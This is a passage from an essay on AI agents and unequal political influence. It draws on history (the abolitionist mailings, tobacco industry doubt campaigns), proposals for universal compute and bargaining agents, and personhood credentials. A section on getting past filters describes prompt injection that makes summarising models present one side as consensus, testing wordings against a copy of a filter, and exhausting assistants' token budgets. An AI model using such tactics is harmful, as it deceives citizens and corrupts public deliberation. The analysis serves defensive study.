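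Estlund accepts that at some level more campaigning could confuse people or drive them away from politics. He doubts that the US had reached that level, partly because people learn from repetition. But he was writing before agents could produce text for almost nothing. In the persuasion experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. So agents can increase the quantity of debate while lowering its quality, which weakens Estlund's assumption that more debate is better.

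### What the positions imply for a swarm

These philosophers were not writing about AI agents, so the verdicts below are extrapolations from what they argued.

| Use of agents | Dworkin (1987) | Rawls and Cohen | Estlund |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner runs a million agents openly and makes true claims | Fair if his wealth is fair | Unfair, because wealth gives him a better chance of influence | Acceptable only if everyone else's input rises too |
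| He does the same with false claims | Wrong as deception, but no more unequal | Unfair as before, and also deceptive | Worse, because the council is more likely to decide badly |
| His agents pose as residents in a consultation that counts replies | Wrong, because it works like extra votes | Unfair, and it also distorts the count | Wrong, because it misleads the council |
| Everyone in the city has a thousand invented neighbours | No inequality of impact | No inequality of opportunity | Still harmful, because agreement no longer tells anyone anything |

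The open campaign divides them most. Suppose a million residents have one agent each, the owner has a million, and the city charges him double and uses the surplus to buy every resident a second agent. At r = 1, his share of influence falls from a half to a third. As Estlund's principle requires, everyone, including the owner, has more agents than if the city had allowed only one each. But the owner still has 500,000 times as many as anyone else, which Estlund would almost certainly call too unequal. In the voucher example, the ratio between the largest and smallest contributors is about thirteen to one.

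Everyone agrees that using false identities in a counted consultation is wrong. Even Dworkin, the most permissive about influence, wanted citizens to have equal impact, and an invented resident whose reply officials count acts much like a forged vote. The student who sent millions of fake net neutrality comments wasn't very wealthy, so Rawls's objection to the power of money doesn't apply to him, but the objection to false identities does, because he took more than one person's place in the count.

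Outside the counting of votes, synthetic consensus wrongs listeners as well as rival campaigners, so an objection based only on equality is incomplete. If every member of a residents' group had the same number of invented neighbours, nobody would have an advantage, but the group would still be useless for finding out what the neighbourhood thinks.

### Headcount and the abolitionist mailings of 1835

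How much the number of supporters should matter depends on the question. Dworkin called a question *choice-sensitive* if the right answer depends on what people want, as it does when a city decides whether to build a sports centre. The question of night flights is largely choice-sensitive, because the number of people who lose sleep helps determine whether a ban is right. Whether a farming practice is cruel is *choice-insensitive*, because a wrong practice is still wrong when four fifths of the public approve of it.

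The number of people who hold a view might be evidence of whether it is right. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that if each person is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right. With 1,001 people who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.9% of cases. But if each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is wrong just as reliably. So if a shared prejudice makes each person more likely to be wrong than right, the majority of a large group is a worse guide than a single person.

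American slavery is the clearest example. In 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society, which campaigned for immediate abolition, set out to raise $30,000 to send its publications across the country, especially to the South. Lewis Tappan, a New York silk merchant who funded the movement with his brother Arthur, ran the campaign. According to an extract in Time from J. D. Dickey's *The Republic of Violence*, the society used steam presses and the postal service to send more than a million pieces of mail, including 175,000 from New York in five weeks. Volunteers looked up the names and addresses of ministers, politicians and businessmen.

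The great majority of Americans disapproved of the abolition movement. In Charleston, South Carolina, a mob broke into the post office and burned the mail while 3,000 people watched. President Andrew Jackson called for a national censorship law, according to Philanthropy Roundtable. Abolition would have lost heavily in a count of free people. It might have won in South Carolina if enslaved people were included, since they were more than half the state's population in the 1830 census. Nationally they were about two million out of nearly thirteen million, so abolition would probably have lost even then.

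An equal limit on spending would have made the campaign very difficult. If nobody could have given more than a dollar, the society would have needed 30,000 donors for a cause that most people rejected. This is a serious problem for Rawls and Cohen, because the Tappans' wealth gave them the kind of advantage that both philosophers opposed. Rawls could reply that his principle describes a just society and doesn't bind people trying to end slavery in a deeply unjust one. That reply is reasonable, but someone would have to decide which causes deserve the exemption, and in 1835 most Americans would not have chosen abolition.

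The Tappans also disagreed with most other rich men, and abolition benefited because they did. Southern customers boycotted Arthur Tappan's firm, and bankers and merchants in New York urged the brothers to give way because the city's trade depended on the South. If influence had followed the total wealth on each side, slavery would have won by an even larger margin than it did in public opinion.

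It is unclear how many minds the mailings changed. American Experience's *Burning Abolitionist Literature* describes the result as a wave of repression, while Dickey writes that the campaign brought the cause more attention than it had ever received. There was at least one important convert, William Henry Brisbane, a minister and slaveholder in South Carolina. According to *Ablaze* (2022), he read abolitionist pamphlets in the 1830s and found that he couldn't fully answer their arguments. He came to denounce slavery, freed most of the people he held and helped many of them move with him to Ohio.

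In September 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society printed a circular under its leaders' names. In the circular, described in Freeman's *Autograph Letter, signed on Printed Circular of the American Anti-Slavery Society*, the Tappans and others agreed that their publications were "incendiary", if that meant arguments and facts against slavery. Readers could see who was behind the campaign and reply, but Southern postmasters and mobs kept many people from reading the argument.

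In 1849 Brisbane became more secretive, writing new pamphlets for white South Carolinians who owned no slaves and signing them "Brutus" or "A True South Carolinian". The pamphlets argued mainly that a few rich slaveholders ran the state at everyone else's expense. John Barrett, a young man from the Midwest, travelled through South Carolina and collected addresses while pretending to gather facts for a reference book. The authorities in Spartanburg arrested him, and he died while awaiting trial.

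Brisbane had good reason to hide his name. Being caught with his work could carry a death sentence, and a dissenter who must sign his name may say nothing. One of his pseudonyms was also roughly true, since he had grown up in South Carolina. But readers who received pamphlets under several names might have thought that several local men held these views. A single pseudonym could have protected him without misleading readers about how many people agreed.

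### Money and the tobacco industry's campaign of doubt

In December 1953, after two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. With the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, its purpose was to insist that there was no proof that smoking caused disease. In January 1954 the committee published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers, which reached an estimated 43 million people.

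The advertisement named its sponsors, 14 tobacco companies and trade associations (*TIRC Announced*), so readers could see who was paying and discount the message. The committee was harder to judge. It presented itself as a scientific body, but Hill & Knowlton ran it and housed it one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building (Tobacco Tactics, *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*). *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (Brandt, 2012) describes how the tobacco industry created a scientific controversy by giving academics financial ties to the industry. People who trusted these scientists as independent experts were partly hearing from a single source, the industry.

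The evidence against smoking was already strong. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and told the company that clinical studies tended to confirm the link with lung cancer. In June 1954 Hammond and Horn reported that, among 187,766 men, regular cigarette smokers had a death rate 63% higher than those who had never smoked, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Covering Cancer?*. Neither finding stopped the campaign. An industry lobbyist later described the strategy as creating doubt about the health charge without denying it.

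Creating doubt costs less than creating belief. The tobacco industry only had to convince smokers that experts disagreed, because people who think a question is open may well keep smoking until it is settled. Equal spending by health charities therefore wouldn't have cancelled out the campaign, since people who hear equally from both sides may conclude that the matter is unsettled. According to *The Policy Dystopia Model*, the campaign also spread doubt about science in general.

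Here too, the number of people who held a view was a poor guide to whether it was true. In January 1954, Gallup found that 41% of Americans thought smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, so most either disagreed or were undecided. By 1999 the share was 92%. This rise is some evidence that arguments matter even when one side has far more money, but it took 45 years, and the delay harmed the health of smokers who trusted the industry in the meantime.

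The tobacco industry or its agents sometimes misled the public about how many separate voices there were. In early 1968 the National Enquirer published an article under the name Charles Golden that called the link between smoking and cancer "bunk". Its real author was Stanley Frank, who had written a similar article for the magazine *True* under his own name and had gone to work for Hill & Knowlton. A reader who saw both articles would have counted two sceptical journalists. Hatchard, Fooks and Gilmore (2016), in *Standardised tobacco packaging*, found a similar problem in Britain between 2011 and 2013. Of the 109 organisations that opposed plain cigarette packs, excluding tobacco manufacturers and packaging companies, 82 had a financial relationship with at least one tobacco company. Some of the 82 may have believed what they said, but a minister who counted 109 independent objections would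 have counted about four times too many.

Many of the industry's secrets came out through whistleblowers and lawsuits, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*. A company that used obedient AI agents to run a similar campaign might have no scientist in Teague's position and no employee willing to take documents to a lawyer.

### What moral argument needs

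The Tappans and the tobacco companies both had far more money than ordinary citizens and used it to reach millions of people. Getting rich doesn't make patrons more likely to be right. The tobacco executives paid for a false claim because it protected their profits, while the Tappans lost customers because of their campaign. Even a good patron's judgement shouldn't be trusted on every question. In 1840 the brothers and about 300 supporters left the American Anti-Slavery Society in a dispute over strategy, and the wing that kept the society also supported women's rights, according to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Abolitionist Movement*.

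A defender of patrons could answer that money buys only a hearing, and that true views gain more from a hearing than false ones. Brisbane's conversion fits this, and so does the eventual failure of the tobacco campaign. But people remember the funded minorities that turned out to be right, and these two cases are famous partly because most people now agree on how they should have ended. The defence also works only if the other side can reply to the same audience. In Charleston in 1835 the majority burned the abolitionists' pamphlets, and after 1954 the tobacco industry answered the scientists through a body it falsely presented as neutral.

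On choice-insensitive questions, a minority needs enough access to put its best case to people who disagree, and its opponents need the same chance to reply. This requires less than equal influence. It would let an animal welfare group with one generous donor campaign against a farming practice that four fifths of the public accept, and it would let farmers answer. It would also give people a reason to object to a million open agents if they filled the inboxes and feeds that the other side needed, even if every message were true.

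Listeners also need to know roughly how many people stand behind what they hear. In the dispute over night flights, the council needs that number to weigh the residents' interests. In a moral dispute the number doesn't settle who is right, but independent agreement is still some evidence, and a listener can't use it if she has counted one principal as a thousand people. She doesn't need to know anyone's name. A pamphlet signed "Brutus" meets this condition if readers know that one person wrote it, and so does an anonymous letter from the nurse. A thousand letters from the owner's agents meet it only if each shows that it comes from the same man.

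## One assistant for every person: whether parity holds against large spenders

The nurse can make her case to people who disagree with her only if she can reach them, and the airline owner can pay to reach far more of them. Several people in the AI industry think AI could narrow this gap, because an assistant that writes, researches and negotiates may soon be cheap enough for everyone to have one. Some would give each person an allowance of computing power, and others an agent that bargains or argues on that person's behalf.

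### An allowance of computing power

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested in 2024 that "universal basic compute" might make more sense than a universal basic income. Compute is the processing power that AI models run on. According to TechSpot, he imagined that everyone would get a share of the compute behind GPT-7, a future model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research.

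In July 2025, Altman put numbers on the idea in an interview with the comedian and podcaster Theo Von (Fortune, 2025). He supposed that the world's AI systems produce 20 quintillion tokens a year (20 followed by 18 zeros). Tokens are the pieces of words that AI companies use to measure text. Markets would distribute 12 quintillion as usual, and the world's 8 billion people would share the other 8 quintillion equally. That is a billion tokens each, according to Moneywise, which corrected his arithmetic. People could use, sell or pool their tokens.

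A letter of 300 words takes about 400 tokens, so a billion tokens would let the nurse write 2.5 million letters a year, or about 6,800 a day. Every other resident could do the same. With an allowance that large, nobody would be short of text, and people would compete for whatever was still scarce, above all readers' time.

OpenAI has since taken similar ideas to governments. In August 2025 it argued for a "Right to AI" in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*. In an April 2026 policy paper it put access to AI on a par with literacy or electricity, according to The Decoder. A passage from the paper, quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, says that people should have useful, affordable and private AI that gives them "real influence at work, in markets, and through democratic processes", and that taking part in the economy should not depend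 on having the most powerful models. OpenAI's web page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls these ideas "early and exploratory".

A company that sells AI would gain from a public subsidy for it. A critic at Tech Policy Press writes that OpenAI's proposals would build the company further into the economy while governments paid for the expansion. Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* reports that Altman has said people will buy intelligence "on a meter", like water, and adds that prices could rise sharply if companies can't build enough computing capacity. In a shortage, an allowance in tokens would protect the nurse better than one in money, because it would buy the same amount of text at any price, but she would also be more tempted to sell it.

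### Agents that bargain for their owners

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, starts from an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. If bargaining took no time or money, Coase argued, a polluter and the neighbours could settle their dispute privately. In practice, finding everyone affected, agreeing terms and enforcing them takes too much of both. Krier expects personal agents to make all three quick and cheap.

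At the airport, each resident's agent would submit the lowest payment that resident would accept for a year of night flights. Software would add these sums into a single price, which the airline owner's agent could accept or reject. Suppose 10,000 residents would each accept £200 on average, or £2 million in total. If the flights earn the airline £3 million a year, the owner pays and the flights continue. If they earn £1.5 million, he stops them.

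The owner doesn't have to organise anyone, and this scheme would remove that advantage of wealth. Krier thinks the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and act as a "digital union". The coalition helps the nurse even if the owner has far more agents, because it can refuse his offer.

The price still depends on people's wealth. Krier concedes that a poor farmer might accept a low price for the right to pollute because he needs cash. If residents of a poor district would accept £100 and those of a rich one would ask for £1,000, the airline's owner would route his planes over the poor district. The price also depends on who holds the right at the start. If the law lets the airline fly at night, the residents have to pay the owner to stop.

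Krier therefore separates commercial deals, which are determined by willingness to pay, from community decisions, in which each person has an equal vote regardless of wealth. Night flights could go in either category. The choice of category largely determines the result, so the owner would have good reason to spend money to influence it. Krier leaves such basic questions to democratic politics, which he describes as slow and captured but hopes agents can improve.

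For people who can't afford an agent, he suggests vouchers modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, or a basic allowance of compute with extra support for democratic and legal uses. He expects the cost to fall towards zero, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's. That comparison is fair on quality, but a billionaire can buy a million phones. The quality of agents may also remain unequal. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists on agents that search, negotiate and buy for people, treats the results as depending on the agent's capability and the task.

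Trials of such bargaining have barely begun. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes plans for an event, inspired partly by Krier's essay, at which an agent would propose dinners and help attendees negotiate community decisions. An event like this can show whether agents find agreements that people miss, but it probably can't show how agents cope when one participant has far more money than the rest.

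### Agents that speak for citizens

An agent could also take part in politics for its owner. Supporters of "augmented democracy" imagine giving each citizen a digital twin, a model that knows their views and can express them on far more questions than anyone has time for. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested whether models can learn those views. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the others better than a rule that assumed volunteers always preferred the proposals of the candidate on their side of politics. So a digital twin might represent the nurse fairly well even if she agrees with one party about the airport and another about taxes.

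An agent also has to argue for those views against other agents. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 746 Americans tried this. The researchers, from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, recruited participants through Prolific to match the US population by age, gender, race and political affiliation. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

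Each participant went through three processes in random order and rated them afterwards.

| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The participant argued in person with four AI agents playing invented Americans | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | An AI agent interviewed the participant, then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents | 6.9 |
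| Single AI | One model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

In the first two processes, another AI model drafted the budget and revised it during the discussion. Participants rated these two processes about equally fair, and both fairer than the single AI. Anthis and colleagues say agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches the results of a questionnaire participants filled in after each process. On the scale in the table, agents closed only about half the gap.

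Participants' own preferred budgets also moved, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after agents spoke for them. Part of both figures is probably ordinary inconsistency, since few people divide a budget the same way twice. But the difference suggests that people who send an agent miss a little of the chance to reconsider that makes discussion worthwhile.

Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately. They split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among people, though none had taken part in one during the study. One participant felt their agent "was steamrolled". About 80% were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

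A separate experiment by the same team shows how that might happen. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions among agents that represented simulated people, and gave the agents randomly chosen instructions. They measured each agent's influence by how closely the final budget matched what its simulated owner wanted. Although every agent could send one message per round, agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents that spoke later in the round or asked for specific numbers also had more influence. Asking for honest numbers worked better than exaggerating them. Whether an agent argued from logic or from personal stories made no clear difference.

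People with equal assistants can still have unequal influence. In a group of five, an agent that writes 100 words a turn while the others write 25 each supplies half the text. If everybody learned to ask for long messages, the advantage would disappear and the discussions would become longer. Until then, people who know how to instruct an agent would have the advantage. Owners also have a reason to make their agents stubborn, since participants liked being represented more when their agents were less cooperative. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a "speaking budget", such as ten turns to use at any point, but nobody has tested this.

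An agent's influence also depended on its model. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than agents built on any of the other four models, and those built on Mistral Large had less. The differences were smaller among five models from Google's Gemini family. Differences in influence between models are a problem for proposals that would give most people weaker models than the best ones.

In the experiment with real people, each participant had one agent, and all the agents in a discussion ran on the same model. The results therefore give some evidence of how people feel under parity, but they don't show whether parity would survive if one principal could bring a thousand agents to the discussion.

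### A minimum for everyone or a limit on anyone

Most of these proposals would guarantee a minimum but set no maximum. In Altman's example, 60% of the tokens are sold on the market. Someone who bought a millionth of those would get 12 trillion tokens, as many as 12,000 people receive for free. The nurse would be better off than she is today, but the owner could still run thousands of times as many agents.

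Letting people sell their tokens weakens even the minimum. A tenant who is behind on rent could sell a year's tokens to her landlord, who would then have her share as well as his own. Altman prefers something that people can use, sell or pool because, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, he thinks they want agency and a stake in the future. That is a good reason to make wealth transferable, but an allowance meant to protect political equality is closer to a vote, which most countries don't let people sell.

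Parity, in which AI gives the rich no advantage, would require a limit on how much computing anyone may use for politics and a ban on buying other people's shares of it. The limit would be hard to enforce, because anyone can run an open model on private machines. It might also stop patrons from supporting unpopular causes that turn out to be right. So it matters whether a guaranteed minimum for everyone is enough, which depends partly on how much ordinary people's assistants add up to in money.

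### What $20 a month adds up to

Suppose 100 million Americans each pay $20 a month for an assistant, or receive one worth that much, and use it for politics 1% of the time. Over a two-year election cycle, the political part is worth

100,000,000 × $20 × 24 × 1% = $480 million

Elon Musk gave about the same amount to influence the 2026 elections. News reports at the time put the total at $445.6 million, which covers donations up to 14 October (Mesa, *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*, 2026). Later filings raised it to $486 million (Hindustan Times, *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates*, 2026).

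The 1% is a guess. For someone who uses an assistant for half an hour a day, it comes to nine minutes of politics a month, which may be too much for most people and far too little for a few. The table shows how much the result depends on this figure, using the contest formula, in which a party's weight is its resources raised to the power r.

| Political share of assistant use | Value over two years | Donor's share at r = 1 | Donor's share at r = 0.5 | At r = 0.5, if the donor poses as a million people |
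|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $48 million | 91% | 0.03% | 24% |
| 1% | $480 million | 50% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 5% | $2.4 billion | 17% | 0.005% | 4% |
| 10% | $4.8 billion | 9% | 0.003% | 3% |

If influence grows in proportion to resources, a single donor can match 100 million people who each spend nine minutes a month on politics. If returns diminish as they do at r = 0.5, the donor has little influence under any of these assumptions unless they pose as a million people. At 2025 prices, a million working accounts might cost about a million dollars, or 0.2% of the donor's budget.

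The formula treats the 100 million people as separate parties, but on a particular question many of them would agree with the donor. Suppose 52 million people oppose a policy, while 48 million and the donor support it. At r = 1, the donor's money raises the supporters' share of influence from 48% to 74%. At r = 0.5, it raises their share by about 0.005 percentage points.

Donors can also concentrate their money in one race. Hindustan Times reports that Musk spent at least $215 million supporting Ken Paxton in the Texas Senate race. If 9 million of the 100 million subscribers live in Texas, the political part of their assistants' use is worth about $43 million, so Musk alone spent about five times that amount. Paxton got just under 43% of the vote. One race can't give a value for r, but this one shows that a share of the spending need not produce an equal share of the votes.

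Matching a single donor is also a low standard. NDTV's *Who Is Funding 2026 US Midterms?* (2026) reports that the 20 largest donors gave about $2 billion, roughly 15% of what campaigns and their supporters were expected to spend on political advertising. Total advertising would then be about $13 billion. To match that sum, people would have to use their assistants for politics more than a quarter of the time.

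The comparison favours the donor by counting a dollar of advertising as equal to a dollar of assistant use, although most people ignore the advertisements they see, while an assistant works for someone who already wants its help. It also favours ordinary people, because it assumes that they use their assistants to influence others, when many would only ask how to vote or how a proposal would affect their street. That kind of use may still protect them from being influenced, which is the better argument for parity.

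### The best defence of parity

The owner can send the nurse a million messages, but she has perhaps ten minutes a day for politics. If she chooses what fills that time, the number of messages stops mattering. An assistant could choose for her by reading everything that arrives, dropping repetition, checking claims and replying when needed.

How well this works depends on how the assistant sorts messages. If it judges each message separately and stops 99 out of every 100 from the owner's agents, he can send a hundred times as many, and the nurse will see as many as before. An assistant that sorts messages by what they argue does much better. The councillor has time to read only twenty of her 400 letters, and 380 of the 400 come from the owner's agents. If an assistant finds that the letters contain eight arguments against the ban and five for it, she can read all thirteen. The owner gains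 nothing by sending 38,000 letters instead unless his agents find a new argument, and similar agents soon run out of those. In the contest formula, r for the number of messages falls almost to zero.

An assistant could also check claims faster than a person can. An AI that made claims as fast as in one of the persuasion experiments, and as inaccurately as the most persuasive models in another, would give a resident about eleven false or misleading claims in 15 minutes. She could check few of them before hearing the next, but her assistant could check them all. Participants in those experiments had no such help, so nobody knows how much of the persuasive effect would remain with it.

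Defence also has an advantage over attack here, because the assistant doesn't have to persuade anyone. It only has to give the person it works for an accurate summary, which cheap models already do fairly well. Even with the best model available, the owner would still get only thirteen lines in front of the councillor.

### How a large spender could get past the filters

The owner could try to exhaust the assistants. An allowance of a billion tokens a year is enough to read about 6,800 letters a day, so he could use up the nurse's allowance by sending her 7,000 a day. He can write one letter and send it to every resident for little money, but each resident's assistant has to use its own tokens to read it. Residents can avoid this if their assistants share one filter, the way an email provider blocks a spam message for all its customers at once, but then the owner has to fool only that filter.

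Giving every resident the same assistant may also make the filter easier to fool, because the owner can test his messages on his own copy before he sends them. If one wording in a thousand gets through, his agents could find about ten that work by trying 10,000, which would use about three days of one person's token allowance. Those ten would probably work on everybody. If residents used assistants from several companies with different settings, he would need to repeat the search for each.

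He might also write messages that take control of the assistant. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as an order to describe one side's arguments as the consensus. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks on models that summarise public deliberation, using data from a 2023 experiment in the United Kingdom. The attacks can amplify some views or suppress others, and their success varies with how opinion is divided and with the rhetoric used. Gudiño-Rosero also investigated ways to make models more resistant, including a program that detects injections before the model reads them. Such defences have to stop every attack on every resident's assistant, because the owner needs only one to succeed.

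A reader who commented on Krier's essay compared this to the job market. AI lets applicants send out customised CVs with almost no effort, which makes it harder to match people to jobs, and AI interviewers may make it easier again. The reader called it an arms race with no obvious winner, and added that some effort is useful because it shows how much a person cares. A handwritten letter from the nurse used to show the councillor that someone had given up an evening to write it. Once assistants write all the letters, a filter can recover the argument but not how much the sender cares.

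People would also have to use the filters. Suppose the owner's campaign of conversations would move average opinion in the city by 1.3 points if nobody had a filter. If 70% of residents had an assistant that turned his agents away, the effect would fall to about 0.4 points, which could still decide a close vote. The other 30% might be easier to persuade than average, since people who don't bother with a filter may also know less about the issue.

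A filter that works too well would hurt moral minorities. If four fifths of the public accept a farming practice, most of them would rather not hear that it is cruel, and many would tell their assistants to block such messages. In 1835 abolitionists mailed pamphlets to people who hadn't asked for them, and a mob burned the mail. With a modern filter, each recipient could have refused the pamphlets unread. William Henry Brisbane, a slaveholder who could not answer the pamphlets' arguments, might never have seen them. An assistant could counter this by occasionally showing its owner the best argument against her view, but only if she wanted it to.

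Finally, the company that makes an assistant decides what it will filter or say. Krier expects competition to keep assistants loyal, because users can leave a provider whose agent serves them badly. That should work when users can see the failure, such as a wrongly booked flight. But a user can't easily notice that her assistant summarises one side's arguments slightly better than the other's. Such a bias could sway more people than a swarm could. Some of the companies that would provide the assistants, and some of their executives, also spend money on elections.

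### Where parity is likely to hold

A referendum on night flights is the most favourable case for parity, because each resident has one vote, both sides know the date, and the question is simple enough for an assistant to explain. The owner's agents would have their greatest advantage over volunteers in the final week. Assistants would be most useful then too, because they don't have to be recruited and can answer his agents at any hour. Parity would probably hold if most residents had a reasonably good assistant, the assistants came from several makers, and the nurse's group could still reach people who had not heard from it. It would probably fail if residents left their assistants unused or all relied on one that the owner had learned to fool.

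The case is much less favourable to residents when a committee decides whether the council discusses the ban at all. Few residents will ask their assistants about that decision, so their political use of the assistants on it is close to zero, and the owner's share of influence rises towards 100% at r = 1. Filters on residents' phones also don't affect whom the committee's members meet in private.

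Online forums need protection that a personal assistant can't provide. If thirty fake neighbours join the residents' group, the nurse's assistant sees the same thirty profiles she does. It may notice that they use similar phrases, but it can't check who pays for them. The moderators or the platform would have to do that, since only they can see how the accounts connect.

The council has the same problem in a consultation. Its own assistant could sort 20,000 letters by argument in a few minutes, which would be enough if the council wanted only the arguments. But if it also wants to know how many residents support the ban, the text of the letters won't show whether they came from 20,000 people or one.

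## Tying political voice to real people: identity checks, comment rules and spending limits

A council that wants to know how many people are behind 20,000 letters could ask each sender to prove that they are a separate person. It could also change how it counts letters, so that senders gain nothing by using false names. But only a limit on spending could stop the airline owner from campaigning on a huge scale under his own name.

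### Why a network can't count its own members

In a 2002 paper, John Douceur, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, described an attack in which one member of a network poses as many. He named it the Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. In a network whose members know one another only through messages, a member can test whether two strangers are separate by giving both a hard calculation at the same moment, since one ordinary computer couldn't finish both in time. But a computer five times as powerful as the weakest honest member's can pass as five strangers. If the tests happen at different times, one computer can take them in turn and pass as any number. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a network is safe from the attack only under unrealistic conditions, such as members having nearly equal resources.

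Parity means nearly equal resources, but the owner has a million times as much as the nurse. If a residents' forum tested each account's computing power, she could open one account and he could open a million. A fee for each account has the same weakness.

Other common checks are also becoming less effective, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024). AI can solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots and can fake a selfie with a driving licence, and phone numbers and email addresses are too easy to get in bulk. The paper, whose 32 authors include staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, argues for a check that relies on AI being unable to turn up in person or break modern cryptography.

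### How a personhood credential works

Suppose the city's consultation on night flights accepts comments only from people with a personhood credential. To get one, the nurse enrols with an issuer, such as the tax office. She shows a document that she could only have obtained in person, the issuer checks that it hasn't given her a credential before, and her phone stores the new one.

When she comments, the council's website requires proof that she has a credential. Her phone sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation showing that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also sends a pseudonym that is always the same for this website but different for every other, so the website can reject a second comment from her. The website never receives her name, and the issuer never learns that she commented. Even if the council and the issuer compared records, they couldn't connect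 the comment to her through the credential. She has to renew the credential from time to time, which limits what a thief or buyer can do with it.

Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, so that nobody has to trust a single authority. If the council accepted credentials from five issuers, each resident could comment five times. The owner's million agents would then count as at most five residents.

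Some governments already run related systems. Adler and colleagues single out British Columbia's Person Credential as especially relevant. They contrast such credentials with Estonia's national identity card, which lets citizens sign contracts online but doesn't hide who is signing. The European Union requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026.

The best-known private system is World, from a company that Sam Altman co-founded. It photographs people's irises to check that nobody enrols twice, and in many countries it has paid them cryptocurrency to take part. In 2024, data protection authorities in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop collecting scans. In January 2025, Brazil's authority barred it from paying for scans because payment could interfere with free consent.

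### Privacy, exclusion and rented credentials

A credential could in principle help dissenters. William Henry Brisbane signed his antislavery pamphlets with several pseudonyms, and a credential could have let him show that they came from one person while he stayed anonymous. But he would have had to enrol first, and the obvious issuer would have been the state whose laws he was attacking. Having several issuers would have helped only if he could reach one he trusted. A credential also doesn't stop websites from recognising people in other ways, such as through their browsers.

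Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identification. If 5% of the residents under the flight path lacked the right papers and all of the airline's employees had them, the consultation would undercount the people who lose sleep. Schroeder and colleagues suggest checking accounts periodically to catch hijacked ones and letting verified people post anonymously.

The hardest problem is that people can lend their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect that if a website lets one credential open any number of accounts, "authentication farms" will appear, where people prove they are human and then hand the account to an AI. Workers already solve bot-detection puzzles in a similar way, for a fraction of a cent each. A limit of one account per person makes lending less useful, but the owner could still pay 10,000 residents £10 each to lend their credentials. That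 would cost him £100,000, far more than the nurse's group could afford.

He would also have to trust 10,000 people to keep quiet. If each had a one in a thousand chance of telling a journalist, a leak would be almost certain. Credentials would therefore restore some of the protection lost when obedient agents replaced staff who could talk. That protection is weaker against small campaigns. With 85 lenders, one for each email in the Bay Area campaign, the chance of a leak would be only about one in twelve.

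### Moltbook and the number of agents per person

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026, shows what happens when nobody limits agents per owner. Its agents post, comment and vote on one another's posts. The site advertised 1.5 million registered agents. When researchers at the security company Wiz found that its database was open to anyone, they saw only about 17,000 owners, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*:

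1,500,000 ÷ 17,000 ≈ 88 agents per owner

This average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had. If one person had registered a million agents, which Wiz says was possible with a simple program, the other owners would average about 29 each. The 17,000 are also accounts, and one person may have had several.

Moltbook couldn't tell whether an agent was an AI, so people could post as agents. Wiz published the record of one account that had a reputation score of 502,223 but only 18 followers. Someone may have used many agents to vote for it, though anyone could also have changed the score in the open database. Readers who took the votes as a measure of what many independent agents thought would have been misled.

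Adler and colleagues propose that an agent could carry proof that a real person has authorised it. If the proof included that person's pseudonym for the site, a network like this could show posts from all 88 of an owner's agents but count their votes as one. The council could treat the owner's swarm the same way. It would still have to read whatever the agents wrote, and a million agents could still contact residents elsewhere.

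### What officials do with mass comments

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, published recommendations in 2021 that distinguished mass comments organised by a campaign, computer-generated comments, and comments submitted in another person's name. It advised agencies to use software that groups duplicates and to let people whose names had been misused ask for the comment, or just their name, to be removed.

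Following this advice would have reduced the 2017 net neutrality comments, 38% of which came from just seven texts, to a manageable number. Software that detects duplicates would be much less effective against letters that a language model had worded differently for each sender. It also can't tell whether the person named on a letter agreed to it. Adler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that few agencies had done anything systematic to filter out false comments.

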